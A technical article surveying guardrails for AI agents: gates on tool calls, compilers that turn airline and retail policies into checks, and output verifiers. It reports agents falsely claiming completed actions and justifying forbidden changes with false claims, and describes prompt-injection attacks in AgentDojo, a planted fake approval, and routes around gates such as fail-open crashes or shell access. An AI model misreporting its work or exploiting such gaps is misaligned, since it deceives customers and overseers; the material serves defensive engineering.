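
The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, so customers entitled to a change would have been refused. Overall success still rose, which shows that a higher average doesn't mean every gate works well. Reddy and colleagues credit most of the gain to the cancellation gate, the only one whose removal lowered success. The last column is weak evidence for that. Removing the passenger-count gate raised success by 4 points even though all its blocks were correct, so differences of a few points may be chance. The 161 correct blocks are better evidence, but they are not 161 separate cases, because a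 stuck agent can propose the same forbidden call repeatedly.

Precision also doesn't measure the violations a gate misses. A cancellation gate that doesn't check the reason for cancelling could have perfect precision and still let an insured customer cancel because of a change of plans.

The reference solution can be misleading too. Zhang and colleagues describe a task whose solution upgrades a basic economy booking and then changes its flights. The agent asked for the flight change first, and the gate refused it, as the policy requires. An audit that only compared calls with the solution would count this as a false block. Yu and colleagues instead use past conversations, counting how many calls a new rule would have refused in runs that ended successfully. Their rule requiring confirmation before a booking would have refused five of six calls. The test can pass an agent that booked without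 asking for confirmation, so some of those refusals may be correct, and a person has to read the disputed cases.

One way to handle a doubtful check is to let it warn without blocking. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested checks on 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions coding agents use to run programs. Two of the checks are exact. The shell's parser tests whether the command is well formed, and a lookup tests whether the program exists. Together they flagged no valid commands and caught the half of the invalid ones that had either fault. A third check compares the command's options with the program's help text. Adding it raised the share of invalid commands caught to 95.8% but also flagged 10% of the valid ones, in every case because the software had failed to extract a real option from the help text. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking on the exact checks and only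 warning on the third. The baggage gate could also warn without blocking until somebody corrects it.

### In the gate or inside the tool?

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates in two settings where they expected little benefit. The first was τ²-bench's retail domain, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, the model succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them. That difference could be chance, but repeating a tool's rules in a gate adds another place for errors, and a bug in these gates blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. The second setting was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use in which bad calls generally return an error. A gate that checked whether the requested tool existed never blocked anything in 200 tasks, and the success rate was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

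A gate adds little when the tool already enforces the same rule. But a tool may enforce one rule but not another. The retail cancellation tool checks that an order is still pending, while the tool that reads orders returned them to agents that had not identified the customer, so Agent-C needed a rule for it. A designer has to check for each rule whether the tool enforces it.

Putting the rule inside the tool has two advantages. The rule then applies to everything that uses the tool, including the company's website, its staff and any agent it adds later, whereas a gate covers only calls that pass through its own harness. The tool can also check and change a booking in a single database operation, so nothing can alter the booking between the check and the change. LedgerAgent's gate reads a ledger of booking details kept during the conversation, which could be out of date by the time of the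 call.

Some rules don't belong in the tool because they apply only to the agent. In the airline policy that Kamath and colleagues reproduce, nobody, including human staff, may change the number of passengers on a booking, so the tool can refuse for everyone. But if a customer asks to cancel a trip that has been partly flown, the agent must transfer them to staff. A tool that refused every such cancellation might also prevent staff from helping, so that rule fits better in a gate around the agent. Rules that depend on the conversation, such as a requirement that the customer say yes, also fit better there unless the harness passes that information to the tool.

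### When the gate crashes

If a booking has no purchase date, the cancellation gate above would crash in many programming languages when it tried to subtract the missing date from the current time. It would never reach its last line, which rejects anything that meets none of the four conditions. Reddy and colleagues' harness runs the call when a gate crashes, so the airline would cancel the booking.

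Agent-C releases a call only when the solver confirms that the call is consistent with the rules. Kamath and colleagues gave the solver a limit of two minutes, and if it runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call. A slow solver could therefore delay legitimate requests, but it can't cause Agent-C to release a forbidden call.

Althoubi argues that mistakenly refusing a valid action is usually recoverable, because the agent receives the refusal and can try something else, while a silent error gives no signal of a problem. For an airline, that favours holding back cancellations and refunds if the gate that checks them crashes. A flight search changes nothing, so it could reasonably go ahead.

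A crash also needs a different message from a rejection. If the agent receives the usual "meets none of the four conditions", it will probably tell the customer that they don't qualify, when the system could not check. A message such as "eligibility check unavailable, transfer to staff" avoids that. If a gate fails open, somebody has to watch the error log, because customers whose forbidden cancellations go through have no reason to complain.

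## How is a written policy turned into checks that a program can run?

The airline gates in the last section began as English sentences. For each of four gates, Reddy and colleagues worked out by hand which tool the sentence concerned, which records would show whether the rule was met, and what the gate should do if a record was missing. A company with a long rulebook would need many more gates, and would have to revise them whenever the rulebook changed.

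A language model can translate the rules quickly, but a gate cannot detect a mistranslated rule and applies it to every call. Yu and colleagues measured how often such mistakes occur in NOMOS, a compiler that turns a policy document into a gate on tool calls. Their employer, Corners, has published the compiled rules but not the software.

### From a sentence to a rule

NOMOS works in four passes, only one of which uses a model. In the parsing pass, code splits the document into clauses. In the extraction pass, a model turns each clause into candidate rules. In the resolving pass, code compares the candidates with the descriptions of the agent's tools, then repairs or rejects those that can't work. The last pass writes out the remaining rules, each with its source sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection. Some compilers also break a compound sentence into rules with one condition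 each, as *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) does for an in-car assistant.

During extraction, the model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list. A person writes that list for each domain, along with the code that tests each condition, while the compiler determines which clauses, conditions and tools belong together. The airline, retail and telecoms lists contain 34 conditions in total. Because the model's answers vary, NOMOS runs the extraction five times and keeps the rules that win a majority vote.

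One sentence of the airline policy becomes this rule:

```
type:       prohibition
tools:      update_reservation_flights
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

When the agent proposes a call to that tool, the gate looks up the cabin and blocks the call if the cabin is basic economy. The rejection message identifies the rule and quotes the policy clause it enforces.

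### Prohibitions, preconditions and missing facts

NOMOS has two types of rule. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition is true, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition is true. If a fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through but a precondition blocks it, as with the two wordings of the 24-hour rule in the first section. Preconditions are therefore the preferred type in NOMOS for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

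A prohibition can fail without anyone noticing. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the messages and files an agent reads. One set of rules for its simulated Slack workspace included a rule against writing to an unknown recipient. The compiler had attached this rule to several tools that have no argument called `recipient`, so its condition was never true and it never blocked those tools. Fifteen of 105 attacks succeeded, all through tools that this rule was supposed to guard.

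### Where the gate gets its facts

NOMOS takes facts from the fields of real tool results and from the user's own messages, and ignores the agent's own statements. This is sensible because, as *The Agent Knew* found, agents sometimes justify a forbidden change with a false claim. An attacker could also plant the sentence "the user has approved this transfer" in a file. If the agent then repeated that sentence, the gate would still have no record of an approval.

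The gate can also let an attack through when it relies on a permitted source. The banking rules in AgentDojo allow payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the gate allowed the agent to send a payment the attacker had asked for, because the recipient was already in that history. An attacker who could add a record, perhaps by sending the user a small sum, might make their own account a permitted recipient. The experiment didn't test this because AgentDojo's attackers can't add records.

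### Why a confirmation works only once

The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes. NOMOS treats that yes as permission for one attempt:

```
customer says yes                   confirmed = true
agent calls book_reservation        gate allows it; confirmed = false
agent calls book_reservation again  gate blocks it
```

Each confirmation can be used only once, because otherwise a yes to one change could authorize every later change in the conversation. But this rule can also block a change the customer has approved. In one run, the customer agreed to a booking and the call failed because of a data-format error. The agent retried, and the gate blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then blamed "a system restriction" and transferred the customer to staff instead of asking them to confirm again.

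Yu and colleagues defend the block by arguing that an agent retrying on its own can drift from what the customer approved. That risk is a good reason to compare the two calls, but a weaker one for requiring new approval every time. If the first attempt changed nothing and the flights, passengers and price are the same, the gate could reasonably accept the original approval.

Single-use confirmation also requires a customer who approves three changes at once to say yes three times. The policy asks for confirmation before "taking any actions" that update the database, which could mean one yes for each change or one for the whole list. The researchers collected 109 calls that the compiled rules would have refused in runs that had succeeded without a gate, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge each call against the policy. It judged 57 permitted, and 48 of those judgments depended on whether one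 yes could cover several changes.

### Rules that can't work

The retail policy says the agent must authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model translated this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. But the agent can only authenticate a customer by using one of two tools, which look the customer up by email or by name and zip code. The rule blocked these too, so the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any tool.

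NOMOS can find this fault without understanding the policy. For each condition $c$, a person has listed the tools $E_c$ that can lift the block and the argument names $R_c$ that the condition reads. If a candidate rule guards the tools $T$, and tool $t$ accepts the arguments $P_t$, the compiler keeps only

$$T' = \{\,t \in T \setminus E_c \;:\; R_c = \varnothing \ \text{ or } \ R_c \cap P_t \neq \varnothing\,\}.$$

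A rule can't guard a tool if calling that tool would lift the rule's block, or if the tool lacks the argument the rule has to read. The authentication rule therefore guards every tool except the two lookup tools. If a rule has no tools left to guard, the compiler rejects it.

| Fault in the candidate rule | How the compiler finds it | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocks the tool that would lift the block | compares the guarded tools with those that can lift it | 0 | 4 |
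| demands confirmation for a lookup | compares the guarded tools with those that change data | 5 | 0 |
| reads an argument the tool doesn't have | compares the condition's arguments with the tool's | 8 | 1 |
| no tool can ever lift the block | looks for a suitable tool in the domain | 5 | 0 |
| covers "all tools" and can't be narrowed | looks for specific tools to attach it to | 11 | 2 |
| **Total faulty** | | **29 of 79 (37%)** | **7 of 53 (13%)** |

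The percentages are shares of everything the model proposed in its five attempts, including many duplicates. After repairs, rejections and voting, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

To find out what the checks contributed, the researchers froze a separate batch of candidates and compiled it without any of them. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Of the 91 airline candidates it proposed, six read an argument that the tool didn't have. It also produced a rule requiring authentication before the agent could use any of the 14 airline tools, although none of them authenticates anyone.

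NOMOS checks rules one at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool the other needs. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

### Testing rules on old conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still reverse the policy. The telecoms policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. A development version of the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed the structural checks because the tool and its arguments were all real.

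The replay test from the last section can catch such mistakes by counting the calls a rule would have refused in successful runs that had no gate. The backwards rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, or 96%, which is above the 90% at which NOMOS flags a rule.

The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it was correct and refused none of 44 calls in the replay. NOMOS evaluates each combination of rule and tool separately, because discarding the whole rule would also have removed the correct check on this tool.

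Replay needs no new test cases and no model, but it can only test rules on calls the old agent made. The airline agent never sent a compensation certificate in a successful run, so replay could not assess the confirmation rule for that tool. A rule that is wrong only some of the time can also stay below 90%.

The basic economy rule shown earlier has this last problem. The tool it guards changes cabins as well as flights, and the policy lets basic economy customers change cabin. In the replay, the rule refused 15 calls that changed only the cabin. The policy permitted at least four of those calls, but the replay didn't flag the rule. Claude found other faults with the remaining 11 calls, such as how the agent had presented the price.

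### What the compiled rules prevented

The researchers ran Gemma 4 26B on the τ²-bench airline and retail tasks with and without the compiled gate. They counted violations using separate rules they wrote by hand, because the compiled rules could not detect violations of any policy requirement they left out.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
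| calls that change the database | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| the same, if one yes can cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| runs that succeeded | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| runs that succeeded without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Violations fell substantially under either reading of the confirmation rule. In the airline domain, this was partly because the agent made only a third as many changes with the gate as without it. In retail, it made nearly as many changes as before, so the fall there reflects better compliance. The differences in overall success rate could be due to chance in both domains, although the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed on two, three or four attempts in a row.

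Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One specifies where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. The compiler had extracted candidate rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy and 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy. A missing rule produces no error, so someone has to find it by comparing the finished rules with the document.

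The hand-written rules also wrongly treated every cabin change in basic economy as a violation, so they could not expose the compiled rule's error. Correcting this would lower the ungated airline rate only from 66.3% to 63.5%, but the shared mistake shows that two translations of the same policy can contain the same misreading, even when one is meant to check the other.

### The legitimate work it blocked

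The gate blocked much more legitimate work in AgentDojo. The benchmark has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of rules for each of its four simulated settings. Most rules stop the agent from sending or changing anything unless the user has named the recipient, file or web address.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | With gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
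|---|---|---|---|---|
| banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The losses in banking and travel could be due to chance, but the other two are too large to be. A Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The user hasn't given the article's address, so the gate treats it like an address planted by an attacker. The same thing happens when a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only on the bill.

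A gate like this suits work in which users name the people and things they want the agent to act on, but it is a poor fit for an assistant whose job is to act on what it reads. The researchers knew AgentDojo's attacks when they wrote the policies for it, so the zeros on AgentDojo are weaker evidence than the τ²-bench results, where the policies came with the benchmark.

### Tests, proofs and logical rules

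Ideally, a compiler would prove that its rules give the same result as the written policy in every situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can check this directly, because natural language is ambiguous. Other compilers check their output against something more precise, such as a set of tests or a formal specification, which also has to come from someone's interpretation of the policy.

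*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, a system that uses tests to help turn a written policy into guard code. A model matches passages of the policy to tools and invents examples of requests that obey or break each passage, which become the tests. A model then writes the guard code in Python and revises it until it passes the tests or the system runs out of attempts. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that lets developers use ToolGuard in agents they build with Langflow.

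Passing the tests shows that the code handles those examples as the model expected. If the model has read "within 24 hours of booking" as "within 24 hours of departure", the tests and the code will contain the same error. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore scored the guards with 61 tests written by a person. The best guards passed 82% on average when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when GPT-4o had.

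Long documents made the matching worse. When the researchers appended unrelated retail policies to the airline document, GPT-4o's F1 score for finding the relevant passages fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Newer models would probably do better, but company rulebooks contain a lot of irrelevant text. The researchers suggest that an expert review both the matched passages and the finished code.

A proof can cover every input, including ones nobody thought to test. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a policy function in Python and a formal contract made up of preconditions and postconditions, of the kind Hoare introduced. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract. If the proof fails, the model revises the code or the contract, and the verifier tries again.

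The proof doesn't show that the contract is right or that the function receives the right arguments. A model writes the contract, and Miculicich and colleagues say that a person must check that it matches what the user wanted. While the agent is running, another model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. If a rule bans emails to outside addresses and that model misses the only outside address among three recipients, the function will approve the email because the list it received contains no outside address.

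VeriGuard's decisions were all correct on a test of access to hospital databases, and 95% to 97% were correct on a test of restrictions on web use. These results don't show how much the proofs helped. In a separate test of attacks, the team added the components one at a time, and the attack success rate reached zero before they added the verifier.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, which translates policies into Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from facts. Here is one of its rules:

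```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

A Datalog rule can deny an action if it is a protected call and has no approval. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so a missing approval blocks the call. But a prohibition can still fail to block an action when a fact is missing. For example, a rule that blocks emails containing secrets will let one through if nothing has marked the file as secret.

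FORGE also records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, so it can block an outgoing email that draws on both a confidential file and an untrusted document, even if either source would be acceptable alone. NOMOS doesn't keep this record, and its rules mostly concern the call and its arguments.

FORGE guarantees that an action the rules deny never runs, as long as every relevant action passes through the gate and the recorded facts are accurate. It does not guarantee that the rules correctly translate the English policy. Its developers check the translation by asking whether every requirement in the policy has a rule and whether every rule comes from a requirement. FORGE raised the average success rate of three models on the airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. These rates measure task success, so they are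 only indirect evidence that the rules match the policy.

Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon, comes with an analyser that can find conflicting rules and rules that have no effect. In Yu and colleagues' *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), one component writes Cedar policies from prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents, and another runs the analyser and critiques them. On MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, the resulting policies covered considerably more of the source text than earlier hand-coded rules did.

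Yu and colleagues also describe work by Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in which a person guides a model as it translates a policy into logical constraints. A solver then checks every tool call against those constraints, much as Agent-C does. The solver can show that a call satisfies the constraints, and Cedar's analyser can show that the rules don't contradict each other, but neither can detect a rule that was mistranslated, for example with 48 hours in place of the policy's 24.

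### Clauses that call for judgement

Some clauses are hard to code even when everyone agrees on what they mean, such as one that requires the customer to have asked for something. For several AgentDojo tools, NOMOS checks this by looking for verbs such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages. It once blocked the creation of a calendar event because the user had written "add an event" and "add" wasn't among the verbs. In another run, it let an attacker create a calendar event because the user had asked the agent to send an email, and the rule checked only that the user had requested some change.

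One way to handle clauses that can't be turned into checks is to leave them out openly. *VIGIL* (2026) instructs its compiler to write "Unsupported" when it can't connect a rule to the available actions and data. Someone can then rewrite the clause or assign a person to check it. This is much safer than using a rule that looks complete but tests for the wrong thing.

Another approach is to use a model only for the condition that needs it. *Sapien* (2026) lets a policy's author write a condition in ordinary language and passes only that condition to a model, while code enforces the order of the steps and compares the data. For a cancellation, code could check the fare and the purchase date, and the model would decide only whether "my mother has been taken into hospital" counts as a health reason. The model can still get that wrong, but it can't bypass the other conditions.

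*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) relies entirely on a model to decide whether a tool call may run. Its compiler turns the policy into a checklist for each tool that changes data. Before a call to one of these tools runs, a model verifier reads the conversation, the policy and the checklist, and marks each requirement as met or not met. If it blocks the call, it reports what is missing to the agent.

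Their case for doing this is that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A guard that sees only the proposed call can't check these. Let $A$ be the call, $H$ everything that happened before it, and $p(H,A)$ the probability that the call is permitted given both. If a guard scores each call between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared difference between the score and the truth, the lowest average error it can achieve from $A$ alone is

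$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(p \mid A)\bigr].$$

The first term is the doubt that would remain with the full history, and the second is the doubt added by ignoring that history. For example, if 70% of a set of identical booking calls follow a clear yes and 30% don't, the history settles every case, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A guard that checks only the call must give them all the same verdict, so it will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

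Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard on the 50 airline tasks. The figures are pass^4, the chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a task. In each row, the same model served as both agent and verifier.

| Model | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Claude performed worse with ToolGuard because it blocked too many legitimate changes. On tasks that required a change, Claude's pass^4 fell from 50% to 19%. Kang and colleagues say this happened partly because ToolGuard's guards can't read the conversation. *PolicyGuide* says the guards can use the conversation history, so the result may depend on how Kang's team set up ToolGuard. PolicyGuard's gains are clearer for the three models together than for each one separately, and its gains in retail and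 telecoms were only about one percentage point.

The quality of PolicyGuard's verdicts depends on the model that produces them. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and found no significant difference in task success between it and the NOMOS gate. When they switched the verifier to a model they could run locally, their PolicyGuard version had a pass^5 of 16%, compared with 32% for the gate.

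False claims in a conversation can also mislead a verifier that reads it. On airline tasks where the agent should refuse, GPT-5.4 had a pass^4 of 75% without a guard and 100% with PolicyGuard. When the researchers added a false claim that a supervisor had approved the request, pass^4 with PolicyGuard fell to 87.5%.

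## How is the text of an answer checked before the user sees it?

After the airline's agent tries to cancel a booking, it has to tell the customer the result, but the gate on the cancellation tool doesn't check that message. The agent might promise a refund that the fare doesn't allow, include another passenger's phone number, or say the booking was cancelled when the cancellation failed. To stop such a message, the harness has to check the draft before sending it.

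### Draft, check, revise, release

When a check finds a problem, the harness can send the draft back to the model with a description of the problem:

```
problems = none
repeat up to 3 times:
    draft = run_model(conversation, problems)
    problems = run_checks(draft, tool_results)
    if there are no problems:
        release(draft)
        stop
send(FIXED_HANDOVER_MESSAGE)
```

Suppose the draft reads "Your booking is cancelled and your refund is on its way", but the log contains a successful cancellation and no refund. The check reports the missing refund, the model rewrites the sentence, and the harness runs every check again, because a model that corrects one mistake can introduce another. The limit of three attempts prevents an endless loop, for example when two checks require incompatible changes. After the third failure, the customer gets a fixed message, so the harness never releases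 a draft that failed its last check.

### What the checks look for

Format and fixed rules are the easiest to check, because code can determine whether an answer follows them. An airline could require every cancellation message to contain the booking code and forbid links to other companies' websites. Such checks can't detect a well-formed sentence that is false.

Personal data is harder to check. OpenAI's *Quickstart* introduces Guardrails, a software package that adds automatic checks to model calls. Its sample configuration looks for email addresses and phone numbers in the model's output. But a customer's own phone number has the same format as a stranger's, and the agent may need to include it to confirm where it sent a boarding pass. If the harness has recorded which account the caller proved they own, code can compare the number in the draft with the one on that account. Guardrails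 can also mask personal data before the model receives it, so the model can't repeat it.

If the agent answers from documents, a model verifier can compare the draft's statements with the passages the agent was given. OpenAI's *Examples* includes such a check for hallucinations, which are statements a model has made up. The check depends on the documents being right. If the airline has raised its baggage fee but the document still lists the old one, a draft with the old fee will pass.

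Any claim in the draft about a completed action needs to be checked against the log of tool calls. This check would catch the refund claim above.

Safety classifiers are models trained to recognise harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and the most likely category of harm. The harness then releases the text, blocks it, or sends it for review. The classifier's developers used much finer subcategories to build the training data, so that they could trace a mistake to the kind of example missing from that data.

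### When code overrules a model verifier

A model verifier can miss an obvious breach, or the text it is judging can mislead it. One remedy is to run fixed rules after the verifier. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* (2026) gives a working example for moderating users' posts, and the same code could check an agent's drafts. Temporal makes software for running long, multi-step jobs. In simplified form:

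```
verdict = model_verifier(text)      # "safe", "review" or "block"
if verdict != "block" and breaks_fixed_rule(text):
    record the model's verdict and its reasons
    verdict = "block"
```

In the example, a user praises a product and adds an email address for "a special deal". The model labels the post safe because it seems harmless, though promotional. The code then finds the email address, which the site's privacy policy forbids, and changes the verdict to "block". It keeps the model's reasoning in the result so that a reviewer can see what the model got wrong.

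The code's fixed rules can only make the verifier's verdict stricter, so they can block a post that the verifier wrongly approved but can't release one that it wrongly blocked. The rules can also be too strict. An airline that copied the email rule would block "write to our refunds office at this address" until it added its own addresses as exceptions.

### The air-conditioning rule

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* describes a fuller version of the cycle, which researchers at fortiss, an institute in Munich, built in August 2026 for a car's voice assistant. They entered it in a competition based on CAR-bench, a test in which an assistant serves a simulated driver under a written policy. Different tasks test whether the assistant handles ordinary requests, admits when it can't do something, and resolves unclear requests correctly.

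One sentence of the policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it switches on the air conditioning. At the start of the conversation, a model translates this into a rule that code can run:

```
trigger:     set_air_conditioning
read:        get_vehicle_window_positions
look at:     every field named window_*_position
condition:   position > 20
also do:     open_close_window(<that window>, 0)
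```

The driver asks for air conditioning, and the model drafts a single call, `set_air_conditioning(on)`. If the assistant hasn't yet read the window positions, a gate holds the call until it has. The reading shows the driver's window 25% open, the front passenger's 100%, and the two rear windows 0% and 10%.

The code then applies the draft's actions to the latest reading to estimate the car's state after they run. The draft switches on the air conditioning but leaves two windows more than 20% open, so the code returns it with the two missing calls, `open_close_window(DRIVER, 0)` and `open_close_window(PASSENGER, 0)`, and the readings that make them necessary. The model only has to copy the calls into its draft. The code estimates the state again, finds both windows closed and approves the draft. If the model had also closed the rear window that was 10% open, another check would have flagged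 the extra call.

Estimating the future state also catches violations that the draft would create. If the model proposes opening every window to 50% and switching on the air conditioning, the check catches the conflict even if the windows are all closed at that moment, because the estimated state has them 50% open.

The paper's formula for missing actions leaves out any action the assistant has already performed in the conversation, even if it needs repeating. If the assistant closes the driver's window, the driver reopens it, and the assistant then switches the air conditioning back on, code following the formula would not require the assistant to close the window again. Comparing the required state with the latest reading would avoid this.

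### "I have closed all windows"

The fortiss harness has 25 gates written in ordinary code. The completion gate finds each statement in a draft reply that the assistant has performed an action, then looks for that action in the log and in the draft's own tool calls. If the reply contains "I have closed all windows" but there is no `open_close_window` call, the gate sends the reply back. False claims like this one were the most common violation in the tests by Sadon and colleagues.

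The gate accepts a call that is still in the draft, before the call has run. If the window motor then jams, the driver could hear that the window is closed when it isn't. The airline's check would avoid this because it waits for the tool to report success.

A related gate handles false claims that something is impossible. If the assistant replies that it can't check the rear window but never tried to read the window positions, the gate requires it to read them first.

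The harness treats findings differently depending on how certain they are. A missing window closure is a hard finding because code can establish it from the readings, and a hard finding always sends the draft back. Less certain findings are advisory. A model verifier, called the critic, checks these against the conversation and either confirms or discards them. It can't discard a hard finding or add one of its own.

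*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* argues that the only harm a wrong verdict from the critic can do is remove an advisory warning. But the critic could also confirm a mistaken warning, which would send a sound draft back for revision.

This harness is more permissive than the sketch at the start of the section. If a gate crashes, the harness ignores it, so that gate fails open. If hard findings remain when the revision rounds run out, the model, or possibly a stronger one, revises the draft once more. The published algorithm then releases the result without checking it again. The code also drops a finding that keeps requiring a change the model has already reversed, because two gates might otherwise send the draft back and forth until the rounds ran out.

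### What the in-car harness gained and cost

The competition used 30 hidden tasks with three tries at each. The fortiss team ran its harness with Claude Opus 4.8.

| | Organisers' baseline | With the fortiss harness |
|---|---|---|
| success on a single try | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| tasks passed at least once in three tries | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| tasks passed on all three tries | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| tokens per try | 82,000 | 362,000 |
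| time per turn | 3.2 seconds | 19.2 seconds |

The test had few tasks, so the gains amount to one more task passed on all three tries and four more passed on at least one. The entry tied for ninth to eleventh place among 21. Eight tasks passed on some tries and failed on others. The checks work the same way on every try, but the model writes a different draft each time, and the rules don't cover some mistakes.

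The harness did best on the tasks about admitting limits, with 90% success on a single try, and worst on unclear requests, with 50%. The researchers attribute this gap to the limits of code, which can check whether an identifier appeared in an earlier tool result or whether the driver said yes to a question, but not whether the assistant should have asked a question. They did not test the harness with individual parts removed, so the scores don't show which gates helped.

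The harness used more than four times as many tokens and took six times as long to achieve these gains. A driver who asks for air conditioning probably won't want to wait 19 seconds. The paper says that using more tokens didn't produce better scores across the competition, but it reports a moderately positive correlation of 0.435.

### Where OpenAI's guardrails run

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, attaches each guardrail to an agent or a tool, and that placement determines whether the guardrail runs. Suppose the airline's reception agent hands the customer over to a bookings agent, which writes the reply.

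| Guardrail attached to | Does it run? |
|---|---|
| the reception agent's input | yes, because that agent comes first |
| the bookings agent's input | no |
| the reception agent's output | no |
| the bookings agent's output | yes, because that agent writes the final answer |
| the cancellation tool | yes, every time an agent calls the tool |

If the developer later adds a third agent that writes the replies, the output guardrail on the bookings agent will no longer run on those replies, even though the bookings agent's code hasn't changed.

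OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that a tool guardrail can run before or after its tool. Before the tool runs, the guardrail can allow the call, reject it with a message to the agent, or stop the whole run with an error. Afterwards, it can replace the result before the agent receives it, but it can't undo what the tool did. These guardrails cover only function tools that the developer defines, not OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. An agent with shell access might therefore bypass the guardrail on the cancellation tool.

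Input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default. The agent may therefore run tools before a guardrail rejects the input. An airline's agent, for example, could already have cancelled a booking. In blocking mode, the agent starts only after the check has finished. OpenAI recommends this mode when starting the agent before then would be too costly or risky.

A simple coding mistake can make a guardrail block the wrong requests, as in an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails*. The example is meant to stop a customer-service agent from doing maths homework. A model decides whether a request is homework, but the guardrail triggers when the result is false, so it would let homework through and block ordinary requests. The version in *Guardrails and human review* has the correct condition. Testing the code with one homework question and one ordinary request would have exposed the mistake.

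If a check in the separate Guardrails package can't run, the package by default reports that the check found nothing and continues. A misspelled model name in the check's configuration, for example, could switch off the check while every answer appeared to pass it. OpenAI calls this mode "fail-safe", although it fails open, the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by the term. Developers can set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to get an error when a check can't run.

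Akka, which also sells software for running agents, makes the opposite choice for checks that a developer marks as required. If a required check hits an error or times out, its software blocks the content. Akka argues that a check that lets content through when it fails would stop enforcing under heavy load, when enforcement matters most.

When a check runs successfully and finds a violation, the Guardrails package raises an error and blocks the answer. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a developer can suppress that error and handle the result in the application. The application's code then has to withhold the answer.

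### Text the user has already read

When a chat product streams an answer, it shows the text while the model is still writing. The harness can stop the rest of the answer or delete what is already on the screen, but the user may have read that text by then.

The safest method is to hold the whole answer until every check has passed. This is the default in the Guardrails package. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that if a developer turns on streaming, text that breaks the rules "may briefly appear" before a check stops it.

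Holding the answer until it has been checked makes the user wait longer for the first words. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports an average wait of 3.68 seconds when its software held the answer and 0.55 seconds when it streamed. However, the 0.55 seconds is the wait for unchecked text, because the streaming test used NVIDIA's default setting, which shows each piece of text before checking it.

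NVIDIA's software can also check an answer in segments. By default, each segment is 200 tokens long, and the check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous segment to cover sentences that cross the boundary. A 600-token answer therefore gets three checks, of 200, 250 and 250 tokens. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, developers must set `stream_first` to false for each segment to be checked before the user receives it. Smaller segments reach the user sooner but require more checks.

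Checking an answer in segments can miss a problem that depends on distant parts of it. If the first segment names a passenger and the third mentions a medical condition, neither may look like a disclosure on its own, and a 50-token overlap between segments won't put both details in the same check. Also, if a later segment is blocked, the user is left with only the earlier ones. An airline customer might read "Your booking is cancelled" and never receive the sentence about the fee.

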